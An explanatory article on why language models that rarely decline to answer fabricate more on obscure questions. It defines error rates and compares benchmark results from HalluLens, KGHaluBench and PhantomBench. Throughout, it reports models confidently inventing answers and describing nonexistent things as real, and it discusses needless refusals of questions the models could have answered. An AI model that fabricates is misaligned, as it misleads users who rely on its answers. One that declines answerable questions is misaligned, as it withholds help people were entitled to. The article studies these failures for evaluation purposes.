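# Why language models that rarely decline to answer fabricate more on obscure questions

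## Correct, wrong or declined: the outcomes and the rates computed from them

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. Developers then tune the base model into an assistant that answers questions, a step called post-training. When someone asks the assistant a factual question and it has no search engine, it has to answer from what the network retained of its training text. If the network retained nothing useful, the model can decline, for example by saying "I don't know", or it can fabricate, which means giving a name, date or number that looks like an answer but is wrong.

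Models differ enormously in how often they decline to answer. Those that seldom decline tend to give somewhat more correct answers and many more false ones, and the false ones are concentrated on obscure questions. Refusal rate trivially affects fabrication, since a model that declines every question fabricates nothing, but this explains very little. A model may also fabricate a lot because it knows less than its rivals, or because nothing in it reliably separates what it knows from what it is guessing. Telling these explanations apart requires careful definitions and, even more, a careful choice of denominator for each rate.

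### Declining, and things that resemble it

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, the field's term for declining to answer, lists three reasons a model might decline. The question may have no answer, because it is ambiguous or because nobody could know; the model may lack the knowledge; or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Here, "refusal" on its own means declining for lack of knowledge, and "safety refusal" means declining because a request is harmful.

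Refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety can look identical. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses matched requests built from shared templates, such as one asking how to find a certain person's phone number. The model should decline if the person does not exist, because there is nothing to know, and also if the person is real, to protect their privacy. The study found overlapping but distinguishable mechanisms inside the models for the two kinds of refusal, so how a model handles harmful requests is a poor predictor of how it handles obscure ones.

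Hedged answers are harder to classify. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a strict rule for grading such answers. One sample question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup; the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored, and expresses uncertainty about this, counts as incorrect despite the hedge. A response that tells the user to look it up online counts as not attempted.

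Automatic graders sometimes confuse refusals with wrong answers. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran the SimpleQA grader ten times on each response and read the cases where its verdicts disagreed most. Some were soft refusals, which the grader marked sometimes as refusals and sometimes as false claims. One such response said that a television series never gives the exact number of years a character spent in his department, when the expected answer was seven. The problem is probably small in ordinary use, since Haas and colleagues deliberately looked at the least consistent grades, whereas Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with only two of the grades. Terms also differ between benchmarks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another factual benchmark, uses "hedging rate" for the share of questions a model does not attempt.

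### Hallucination and factual error

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and a factual error as output inconsistent with the world. The two usually coincide, but not always. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers Tokyo, it has made a factual error, because the Paris Games have taken place since, but it has not hallucinated, because its training data support that answer.

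If the same model answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination, because the training data do not support the answer and the input neither supports nor contradicts it. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input. For example, if a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination even though the Games were in fact held there. Fabricated answers to obscure questions are extrinsic hallucinations.

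Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose instead to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, which would exclude a wrong answer with an honest hedge. On short factual questions, the choice of definition matters less than one might expect from the arguments about it. Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that every major model has trained on it. They generate questions from its pages and count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or unverifiable against the page. In practice, they measure wrong answers to questions with known answers, as the other benchmarks do. The definitions differ mainly in how they treat recent events and hedged mistakes.

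### Long-tail questions

A few facts appear in training text thousands of times, but an enormous number appear only once or twice. A long-tail question asks about one of these rare facts, such as which U.S. station debuted the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). Haas and colleagues describe SimpleQA as mostly long-tail questions, and they counted 119 in it about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

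The direct way to estimate a subject's rarity is to count how many documents in the training corpus mention it. That requires access to the corpus, and a document can mention a person without giving her birthday. Bang and colleagues use links between Wikipedia pages instead. They score each page by its harmonic centrality, which is the sum, over all other pages, of the reciprocal of the fewest clicks needed to reach it from that page. Pages that many others can reach in few clicks score high. They sort the pages into ten bins by score and draw 500 from each.

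This is a reasonable but rough proxy. It measures how rare a page is, but each question is about a single fact on the page, and even a prominent article may contain details that no other document repeats. For example, one HalluLens sample question is about the rank the film *Honeyland* received in a critics' survey. The pages also come from a collection of Wikipedia articles marked "good quality", a mark that articles on neglected subjects seldom have, so the hardest bin is probably less obscure than it sounds. SimpleQA's question writers instead kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. This selects for difficulty, which overlaps with rarity but is not the same.

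### Three error rates from the same answers

Set partly correct answers aside for a moment. Each question then ends in one of three ways: correct (C), wrong (W) or declined (D), with N questions in all. Accuracy is C/N, so a refusal counts against it exactly as a wrong answer does. Researchers report errors in at least three ways:

- Overall error rate: W / N
- Error rate when answering: W / (C + W)
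- AA hallucination rate: W / (W + D)

Bang and colleagues call the second rate "hallucinated when not refused". The third rate comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis. They also compute a net score from correct minus incorrect answers. Their full denominator includes partly correct answers, but the example below has none.

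| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 43 |
| Wrong | 12 | 52 |
| Declined | 50 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 38% | 43% |
| Overall error rate | 12/100 = 12% | 52/100 = 52% |
| Error rate when answering | 12/50 = 24% | 52/95 = 55% |
| AA hallucination rate | 12/62 = 19% | 52/57 = 91% |

B has the higher accuracy but is worse by every error rate, either about twice as bad or nearly five times as bad depending on the denominator. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate when answering. The AA rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

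The AA hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. A model with 95 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and no refusals has a rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers are false. A model that declines every question gets 0%, the best possible score. Its error rate when answering is undefined because the denominator is zero, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

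The AA rate does make one useful identity available:

overall error rate = (1 − accuracy) × AA hallucination rate

For model B, 57% times 91% gives the 52%. This is why a model that rarely declines gives so many more wrong answers on obscure questions. Suppose accuracy falls to 10% on a set of obscure questions and both models keep their AA rates. B then answers about 82% of the questions wrongly, and A about 17%. Real models might well decline more as questions get harder, and only experiments can settle whether their rates stay the same.

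Real models can differ more than A and B do. On SimpleQA in 2024, Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of questions right and 19.6% wrong and declined the rest, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 8.6% right and 90.5% wrong and declined almost none. The overall error rates are 20% and 91%, but the error rates when answering are 79% and 91%. Haiku's overall error rate was lower mostly because it answered far fewer questions.

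We also can't tell from the counts how many refusals were mistakes. A refusal is false if the model could have answered correctly, and checking this requires making the model answer. Bang and colleagues count every refusal of a question from Wikipedia as false, reasoning that the answer was in the training data. This assumes that a model can recall anything that appeared there even once, which is uncertain for long-tail questions.

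### Error against the share of questions answered

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer to Chow's 1970 work on trading errors against the penalty for declining, and its modern form to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. In this approach, a model answers every question, each answer gets a confidence score, and answers that score below a threshold are withheld. Coverage is the share of questions still answered. Risk is this literature's term for the error rate when answering, which is the share of those remaining answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage at different thresholds gives a curve.

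A single score cannot show both how many questions a model answers and how often those answers are right. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Measured over all questions, the first has the lower error rate (0.05% against 8%) and the second has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither rate shows which model is better at choosing when to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. The paper therefore compares models at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered.

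Now suppose that A and B are the same model with two confidence thresholds. If it has to answer all 100 questions, it gets 43 right and 57 wrong. B withholds the five answers with the lowest confidence, all of them wrong. A also withholds the next 45, of which five are right and 40 wrong. Raising the threshold from B to A involves no learning and only moves the model along its curve. The error rate when answering falls from 55% at 95% coverage to 24% at 50%, with the loss of five correct answers.

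Withholding 50 answers at random would also have cut the overall error rate, from 57% to about 28%, but the error rate when answering would have stayed near 57%. A model that could identify all its own mistakes would have kept all 43 correct answers and only seven wrong ones. Its curve would be better because its error rate when answering would be 14% at the same coverage.

Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula. When some method changes a model's behaviour, the resulting risk at coverage c is

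r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

where r₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything, G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that the method turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered, and G_dis is the share of withheld answers that were wrong to begin with. At fixed coverage there is nothing else to improve. In the example c is 0.5, no answer changed, and 45 of the 50 withheld answers were wrong, so the risk is 0.57/0.5 − 0.9, or 24%.

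G_dis depends on discrimination, which is how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. This differs from calibration, which means that answers with, say, 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. Wei and colleagues tested calibration by asking models for a percentage and by posing the same question 100 times to see how often the most common answer came back. The stated percentages were consistently too high, while for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being right. But even calibrated scores may not help to decide which answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones because they all have the same score.

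The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues report that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 must discard 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. At 0.85 it still discards about 28%, and the figure falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95 or more. These percentages depend on the simulated distribution of confidence, so they show only the rough size of the loss. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 confidence measures on real outputs and found that their link with hallucination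 was often weak and varied greatly across tasks. The tests used three small models from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

Three quantities determine how many questions a model gets right, gets wrong or declines: its knowledge (how much it would get right if it answered everything), its willingness to answer (where the threshold lies) and its discrimination. The prompt can change the willingness to answer without changing the other two. Jackson and colleagues, for example, instruct every model to answer only if it is confident.

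Quite different mixtures of knowledge, discrimination and caution can produce the same counts. Model A might be a separate model from B, one that would have got 20 of its 50 declined questions right. It could then answer 58 questions correctly, compared with about 43 for B, but it would have poor discrimination and a good deal of needless caution. Its row in the table would still read 38, 12 and 50.

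## HalluLens: thirteen models on short questions from Wikipedia

Bang and colleagues ran HalluLens on thirteen models from six developers. They counted refusals separately from wrong answers and sorted the questions by how obscure their subjects were. In PreciseWikiQA, the task most directly relevant to refusals, the answer to each question is a single word or phrase from a Wikipedia page.

### How PreciseWikiQA makes and grades a question

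The questions come from a September 2023 snapshot of 44,754 Wikipedia pages. Each page's harmonic centrality is taken from a public ranking of Wikipedia. The score is higher when fewer clicks separate the page from others. If 100 pages link directly to a page and another 1,000 lead to it in two clicks, they add 100 + 500 = 600 to its score. The ten bins run from 0, the least central and supposedly hardest, to 9, the most central and supposedly easiest. Each of the 5,000 sampled pages yields one question. Bang and colleagues give World War II and the band Maroon 5 as examples of well-known topics, and *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from Madagascar, as an obscure one.

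HalluLens splits each page into sections, picks one at random and prompts Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a question that the section alone can answer. The question has to be objective and specific enough to make sense to someone who has not seen the page. One sample question is who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. In a separate step, the same model writes the answer from the section. If the section does not answer the question, the model writes a new question. If the answer is longer than ten words, HalluLens drops the question. HalluLens generates new questions for each evaluation, so a developer can't train a model on the test, by accident or on purpose.

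The tested model then gets the question without the page. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also acts as judge. It first checks whether the response declines to answer because of missing knowledge, missing access to information or uncertainty. If the response attempts an answer, the judge compares it with the answer key and labels it correct, incorrect or unverifiable.

HalluLens counts both incorrect and unverifiable answers as hallucinations. This is reasonable for questions with one documented answer, but it can penalise a true answer, such as the name of a musician who played on a recording but whom the Wikipedia page doesn't mention. Bang and colleagues don't report the two labels separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

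Human annotators checked 250 of the generated questions and found that 97.2% of the answers in the key were correct. The judge was right about refusals 96.67% of the time and about correctness 95.56% of the time. Over three runs, the error rate when answering had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point, and the other two rates varied less. A gap of several points between two models is therefore very unlikely to be noise.

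One model wrote the questions and the answer key, graded the responses, and was also one of the thirteen models tested, which worries me more.

This might favour answers phrased the way Llama phrases them. The high agreement with human graders suggests that any such bias is small, but the published agreement rates are averages over models, so they can't rule it out.

### Refusals, errors and knowledge across the models

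The table lists eight of the thirteen models, ordered from most to least frequent refusals. The number in a Llama model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Mistral Nemo comes from the French company Mistral. The first three columns come from Bang and colleagues, and the last is 100% minus the percentages of refusals and correct answers.

| | Declined | Error rate when answering | Accuracy | Overall error rate |
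|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 51.3% | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 30.1% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 24.2% | 74.7% |

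Across all thirteen models, the refusal rate correlates at −0.90 with the overall error rate, −0.62 with the error rate when answering, and −0.34 with accuracy. The first correlation is strong partly because a declined question can't produce a wrong answer. The second suggests that models that decline more are also more reliable when they do answer, as one would expect if they withhold their more doubtful answers. I would not rely on the exact values, because there are only thirteen models and those from the same developer share much of their training.

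Willingness to answer is only weakly correlated with accuracy. Mistral Nemo attempts almost every question and gets 24% right, while Llama-3.1-405B attempts fewer than half and gets 32% right.

Models that decline about equally often can still differ widely in how often their answers are wrong. Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3 Sonnet both decline about 57% of questions, yet Sonnet is wrong in 56% of its answers and Llama in 27%. Google's Gemma-2-27B declines 19.2%, about as often as Llama-3.3-70B, and is wrong in 68% of its answers against Llama's 50%. Willingness to answer can't explain either gap, so the models must differ in what they know, in how well they choose which questions to decline, or in both.

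Model size predicts accuracy more consistently than it predicts refusal rate. In all six comparisons between models of the same family, the larger model is more accurate. Bang and colleagues write that larger models also generally refuse less, but refusals rise with size in two of the six comparisons, from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.1-405B and from the 7-billion-parameter to the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

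### Two Llama models of the same size

In HalluLens, the comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, comes closest to an experiment on refusal. The refusal rate fell from 52.0% for the older model to 20.0% for the newer one. Correct answers rose by 9.8 points and wrong answers by 22.3, so about 30% of the added answers were correct (9.8 of 32.0 points).

By comparison, Llama-3.1-70B was right in 63% of the answers it gave. If the two models have the same knowledge, Llama-3.1-70B was declining questions that it had a much worse chance than usual of getting right. If Llama-3.3-70B declined extra questions at random until it answered as few as Llama-3.1-70B, it would get about 24% of all questions right and 24% wrong. Llama-3.1-70B actually got 30% right and 18% wrong, so its refusals were considerably better than random ones.

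Llama-3.1-70B's refusals were far from perfect, though. HalluLens counts all of them as false, but we can use the newer model's results to estimate roughly how many were false in the stricter sense that the older model could have answered correctly. Llama-3.1-70B refused 52.0% of the questions. If we again assume that the two models have equal knowledge, it could have correctly answered 9.8 points of that 52.0, or 19% of the questions it refused. Another 20.0 points are questions that we assume both models declined. Even if Llama-3.1-70B could have answered all of those correctly too, only 57% of its refusals would be false. The true share is probably nearer 19%, since the questions both models declined are presumably harder than the rest.

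Per hundred questions, the newer model gives 9.8 more correct answers than the older one and 22.3 more false ones. The older model is therefore better on these questions if a false answer does more than 0.44 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

All this assumes that the two models know the same things. That is most plausible if Meta built both from one base model, but Bang and colleagues do not say whether it did. In *KGHaluBench*, a benchmark of questions from the Wikidata database, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) list December 2023 as the training data cutoff for Llama-3.3-70B and for the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. This date fits a shared base model but doesn't prove there was one, because Meta could have trained a new network on data up to the same date.

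If the two models share a base model, the difference in refusals comes from post-training, and 30% is a fair estimate of how many of the additional answers are correct when a model refuses less often. If Llama-3.3-70B also has more factual knowledge, some of its additional correct answers come from that knowledge, and Llama-3.1-70B would have got fewer than 30% of the additional questions right. The 30% is also a net figure, because Llama-3.3-70B may have correctly answered some questions that Llama-3.1-70B got wrong, and got others wrong that Llama-3.1-70B had answered correctly.

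The comparison is still good evidence that a developer can greatly change how often a model refuses without changing its size. In the July 2025 ACL version of the paper, Bang and colleagues add that post-training may be why models that rarely decline real questions also tend to accept invented names. The PreciseWikiQA values in that version's tables are the same as in the April preprint.

### Obscure pages and popular ones

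The ten bins connect these results to long-tail questions. Bang and colleagues graph the results by bin and describe the trends in words, but don't give numbers for individual bins. Every model got more questions right on popular pages than on obscure ones. The Llama and Claude models declined more often on the most obscure pages, while GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo seldom declined at any level of difficulty. When models did answer, their error rate was generally higher on obscure pages, and the paper names GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet as examples. Llama-3.1-405B's error rate stayed roughly level.

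These trends imply that the two models' wrong answers are distributed differently. GPT-4o's refusal rate hardly changes with difficulty while its answers get less reliable, so its wrong answers are concentrated on obscure subjects. Llama-3.1-405B should show the opposite pattern. As a hypothetical example, if it declined 45% of questions on the most popular pages and 70% on the most obscure, and 27% of its answers were wrong on both, its overall error rate would be 15% on the popular pages and 8% on the obscure ones. It would also give fewer correct answers about obscure subjects.

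So fabrications can concentrate on obscure questions when refusals don't increase enough to offset the model's weaker knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet declined more questions about obscure subjects, but the answers it still gave were less reliable than its answers about popular ones. Declining more often is therefore not always enough, because a model also has to decline the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

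The evidence is limited, partly because HalluLens graphs the trends without publishing the numbers, and because centrality measures how rare a page is, not how rare each fact on it is. Rare facts on popular pages would normally shrink the difference between bins, so the real effect of rarity may well be larger than the graphs suggest.

LongWiki, the HalluLens task for longer answers, can't fill the gap because it leaves out the obscure half of the pages. Its 250 prompts come from bins 5 to 9 and each call for at least a paragraph, such as a description of the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. Bang and colleagues excluded the harder bins because too many refusals would have left too little text to assess. A model splits each response into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages, and its results matched human judgement on 76.8% of 500 claims. Refusals were much rarer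 than on the short questions, at 8.7% for Claude 3 Haiku and 8.9% for Llama-3.1-405B, but the easier subjects, the longer format or both could explain this. On these fairly well-known subjects, the models with the highest and lowest shares of supported claims both rarely or never declined. GPT-4o declined 0.13% of prompts and had 71% of its claims supported, while Mistral Nemo declined none and had 38% supported.

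### GPT-4o declines less than Claude 3 Haiku and errs less when answering

The same thing happens on the short questions. GPT-4o declines 4% of them and Claude 3 Haiku declines 64%, yet 45% of the answers GPT-4o gives are wrong, compared with 51% of Haiku's. One passage in the preprint gives GPT-4o's error rate as 44.81%, but the tables in both versions have 45.15%.

Haiku still gives fewer wrong answers in total, 18.7 per hundred questions against GPT-4o's 43.3, but only because it gives fewer answers. If GPT-4o declined as often as Haiku but chose which questions to decline at random, its error rate when answering would stay at 45%. It would then get about 20% of all questions right and 16% wrong, which is better than Haiku's 18% and 19%. Any ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones would improve these results further.

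GPT-4o's advantage therefore has to come mainly from knowledge. A model that knows twice as much can attempt almost every question and still be more reliable per answer than a cautious model that knows little. This counts strongly against the idea that a low refusal rate by itself makes a model's answers untrustworthy. It does not show that GPT-4o was right to answer so freely, since it gave 43 false answers per hundred questions, and declining even a modest share of those questions would have helped.

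### Two small models with similar knowledge

The effect of refusals would be clearest in a comparison of two models with equal knowledge that differ only in how often they decline to answer. KGHaluBench includes a pair that comes close, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Robertson and colleagues pick entries at random from Wikidata, with some balancing between common and uncommon types, and ask for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, his place of birth and his children. Each model answered ten sets of 150 questions.

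A small language model first checks whether each response declines to answer. A program then scores the remaining responses against the subject's Wikipedia description, weighting similarity of meaning at 70% and shared words at 30%. Responses above a threshold count as "aligned" and the rest as hallucinated. An aligned response is about the right person or thing, but its details can still be wrong. This filter agreed with human judgement 79% of the time.

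| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Hallucinated | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Declined | 31.2% | 2.5% |

Llama declined 28.7 points more often and hallucinated 28.7 points less often. Gemma's greater willingness to answer produced no additional aligned responses at all.

Robertson and colleagues infer from the equal alignment that the two models have equally broad knowledge. This inference isn't quite safe, because Llama might have given aligned responses to some of the questions it declined, in which case its knowledge is broader than Gemma's. But the results for individual facts support it. Among aligned responses, 52.5% of the requested facts were wrong or missing for Llama and 51.7% for Gemma. Over all questions, each model got between 18% and 19% of the requested facts right. Llama's higher overall benchmark score, 28.9% against 19.5%, comes almost entirely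 from the partial credit that Robertson and colleagues give for declining.

HalluLens tested the same two models and found a less favourable trade-off from declining. Llama declined 83.1% of questions and Gemma 22.9%. Gemma gave 60.2 more answers per hundred questions, of which 9.8 were right and 50.4 wrong, so about 16% of its additional answers were correct. Llama avoided many fabrications but got only about half as many questions right as Gemma did. The results probably differ from those on KGHaluBench because Llama declined far more often on HalluLens. On KGHaluBench it may have withheld only the answers least likely to be correct, whereas on HalluLens it also withheld some that would have been correct. The wording of the questions could matter too, since a model can say more when asked for a general overview than when asked for one name.

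All the models in HalluLens date from 2024. KGHaluBench also covers models from 2025, and their results confirm that a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to the reliability of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined only 0.3%. When they did answer, Sonnet hallucinated in 13.0% of responses and GPT-4.1 in 10.8%. GPT-4.1 also had fewer wrong or missing facts in its aligned responses.

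Two other OpenAI models declined about as often as Sonnet but hallucinated at very different rates. GPT-5 mini declined 49.7% of questions and hallucinated in 7.7% of its remaining responses. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b declined 55.9% and hallucinated in 49.6% of the rest.

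## Questions about things that do not exist

When a model answers questions about real things, its errors depend partly on how much it knows. Asking about invented things largely removes this dependence. If someone asks about a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse and no such shop exists, there is no correct description for the model to recall or come close to. The false acceptance rate is the share of such questions that a model answers as if the thing existed.

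Knowledge still matters a little, because a model that has read a lot about Hong Kong's bookstores can more easily notice that this one isn't among them. Otherwise, the fabrication rate depends on how willing the model is to answer and how well it tells unfamiliar names from familiar ones.

### How HalluLens invents its names

Bang and colleagues use two sets of names. They make the recombined names by swapping words between existing ones, taken from a taxonomic database with over 145,000 records of animals, plants and microbes and from a list of 250,000 medicines. They check that the new names, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, are not in the database, and end up with 2,000 each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. A few might belong to real species missing from the database, but a random pairing of genus and species will seldom match one.

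Language models make up the brainstormed names, which are for businesses in 90 cities, events in 90 countries and products of 25 types, such as a printer from the brand JetPrintIMIO. Bang and colleagues search the web for each name to confirm that nobody uses it, which leaves 1,950 names. Because models are often better at rejecting names they made up themselves, two models propose names and a third combines them. Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo rotate through these roles.

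The tested model receives an open-ended request for information about the nonexistent thing, in one of ten wordings. Llama-3.1-70B then classifies whether the response treats the thing as real. Its classifications matched those of human graders on about 95% of 440 responses.

### False acceptance beside refusals of real questions

The table shows the false acceptance rates of eight models and the share of PreciseWikiQA questions that each declined. The last column is the simple average of the two sets.

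| | Declined real questions | Accepted recombined names | Accepted brainstormed names | Average false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 19.8% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 69.1% | 10.4% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 11.5% | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 60.5% | 13.4% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0% | 40.7% | 7.3% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 66.9% | 14.8% | 40.8% |
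| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 94.7% | 78.0% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 65.9% | 18.7% | 42.3% |

Claude 3 Haiku declines 64% of real questions and, on average, 60% of questions about invented names. GPT-4o declines 4% and 58%. Whether the subject exists therefore greatly affects how often GPT-4o declines but hardly affects how often Haiku does. Although Haiku declines far more real questions, it accepts nearly the same share of invented names as GPT-4o.

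The two kinds of question are not equally hard, since a PreciseWikiQA question requires one specific detail, while a request about an invented name is for any information. Haiku was probably also right to refuse many of the real questions, since half the answers it did give were wrong. But GPT-4o was given the same two tests.

Part of the Claude models' acceptance rate comes from hedged answers. Bang and colleagues quote one about *Koponeniella brandegeei*, an invented plant. The response describes it as a flowering plant native to Mexico and adds that this is about all it can confidently provide. The judge rightly counts this as acceptance, because the description given with confidence is fabricated.

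Across all thirteen models, the refusal rate on real questions correlates at −0.70 with the average false acceptance rate. Most of this correlation comes from the three Llama 3.1 models, which often decline and accept few invented names, and the two Mistral models, which rarely decline and accept many. Among the other eight models, the correlation is only −0.21. Their refusal rates on real questions range from 4% to 64%, but they all accept between 30% and 49% of invented names.

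The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are again the most informative pair. The newer one accepts 41% of invented names, against 24% for the older one. Greater knowledge, which might explain some of the newer model's extra answers to real questions, can't explain this difference, because a model that knows more should, if anything, find it easier to spot an invented name. The newer model must be more willing to answer, worse at recognising that a name is unfamiliar, or both.

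Acceptance also varies widely by subject. Haiku accepts 97% of invented bacteria but 28% of invented medicines. Google's two Gemma models accept 0% of invented medicines because they refuse to discuss any medicine, real or not. This is a safety refusal, so it doesn't show that they can detect invented medicines. When medicines are excluded, Gemma-2-9B's acceptance rate on recombined names rises from 59% to 78%.

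### PhantomBench: newer models and more pointed questions

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models, the newest from 2025, on a collection of more than 60,000 concepts that do not exist. A program makes all of them by recombining existing words and phrases. For technical terms, it splices two words together ("enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule") and puts the result into an existing term, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". For events, creative works and places, it joins a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Wagner".

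A name stays in the collection only if it has no exact match in Dolma, a public training corpus of over 2.3 trillion tokens (word fragments). Checking Dolma is a much wider search than checking one database, but Dolma stops in 2023, and people may have coined some of the names since.

But a phrase can be new and still have a sensible meaning. One of the supposedly non-existent terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a model could reasonably take the phrase to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug. If it gives that reading without a caveat, the answer counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rates for questions about meaning are therefore probably somewhat too high. Questions about when or where something began don't have this problem.

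Each prompt is a question about the concept's existence, meaning, date or place. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies whether the response declines. Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole collection. Averaged over the four question types, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 7% of the concepts, Qwen2.5-7B 9%, Mistral-7B 34% and Gemma 3 12B 73%. Gemma-2-9B, from the generation before Gemma 3, accepted about 17%, so newer models do not always accept fewer of these concepts.

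Four of these models also appear in HalluLens, with quite different rates. Mistral-7B accepts 86% of the names in HalluLens and Qwen2.5-7B accepts 49%. Qwen accepts more than Gemma-2-9B in HalluLens but less in PhantomBench. A model's false acceptance rate therefore depends on how the names were made up and what the prompt asks about them, and even the ranking of models can change.

False acceptance rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The next table gives these rates for a subset of 1,200 invented events, works and places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which reasons in writing before it answers, ran at its low reasoning setting.

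| | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

When gpt-oss-20b is asked directly whether one of these things exists, it says yes about one time in twenty, but when asked where the thing took place, it names a location or otherwise treats it as real four times in five. The second question implies that the thing exists, and the model usually accepts this.

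This suggests that many fabrications happen even though the model has usable evidence that the name is unfamiliar. The existence question alone doesn't prove this, because a model that always answers "no" would also score well. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) provides a better check by including real names. It tested whether Llama-3.3-70B could tell real people and things from fictional ones, such as Sherlock Holmes, and from made-up names. The model classified 151 of 156 correctly, and four of the five errors were on made-up names. The same model accepts 41% of the invented names in HalluLens. Some of the real names were as famous as Marie Curie, which makes the test easier, but the difference between the two results is still large.

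Neither more parameters nor specialist training reliably reduces false acceptance. Within Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, false acceptance generally falls as models grow from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rises sharply at 32 billion. MedGemma, a medical model, accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 model of the same size. But SaulLM, a legal model built on Mistral, accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with Mistral's 64%.

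For gpt-oss-20b, more reasoning seems to help. When the model was asked where an invented technical term comes from, its acceptance rate fell from 73% to 44% at the medium setting. But at that setting it reached a final answer only a quarter of the time before running out of space, and Jung and Gonen computed the rate from those responses alone, which may have been the easy ones.

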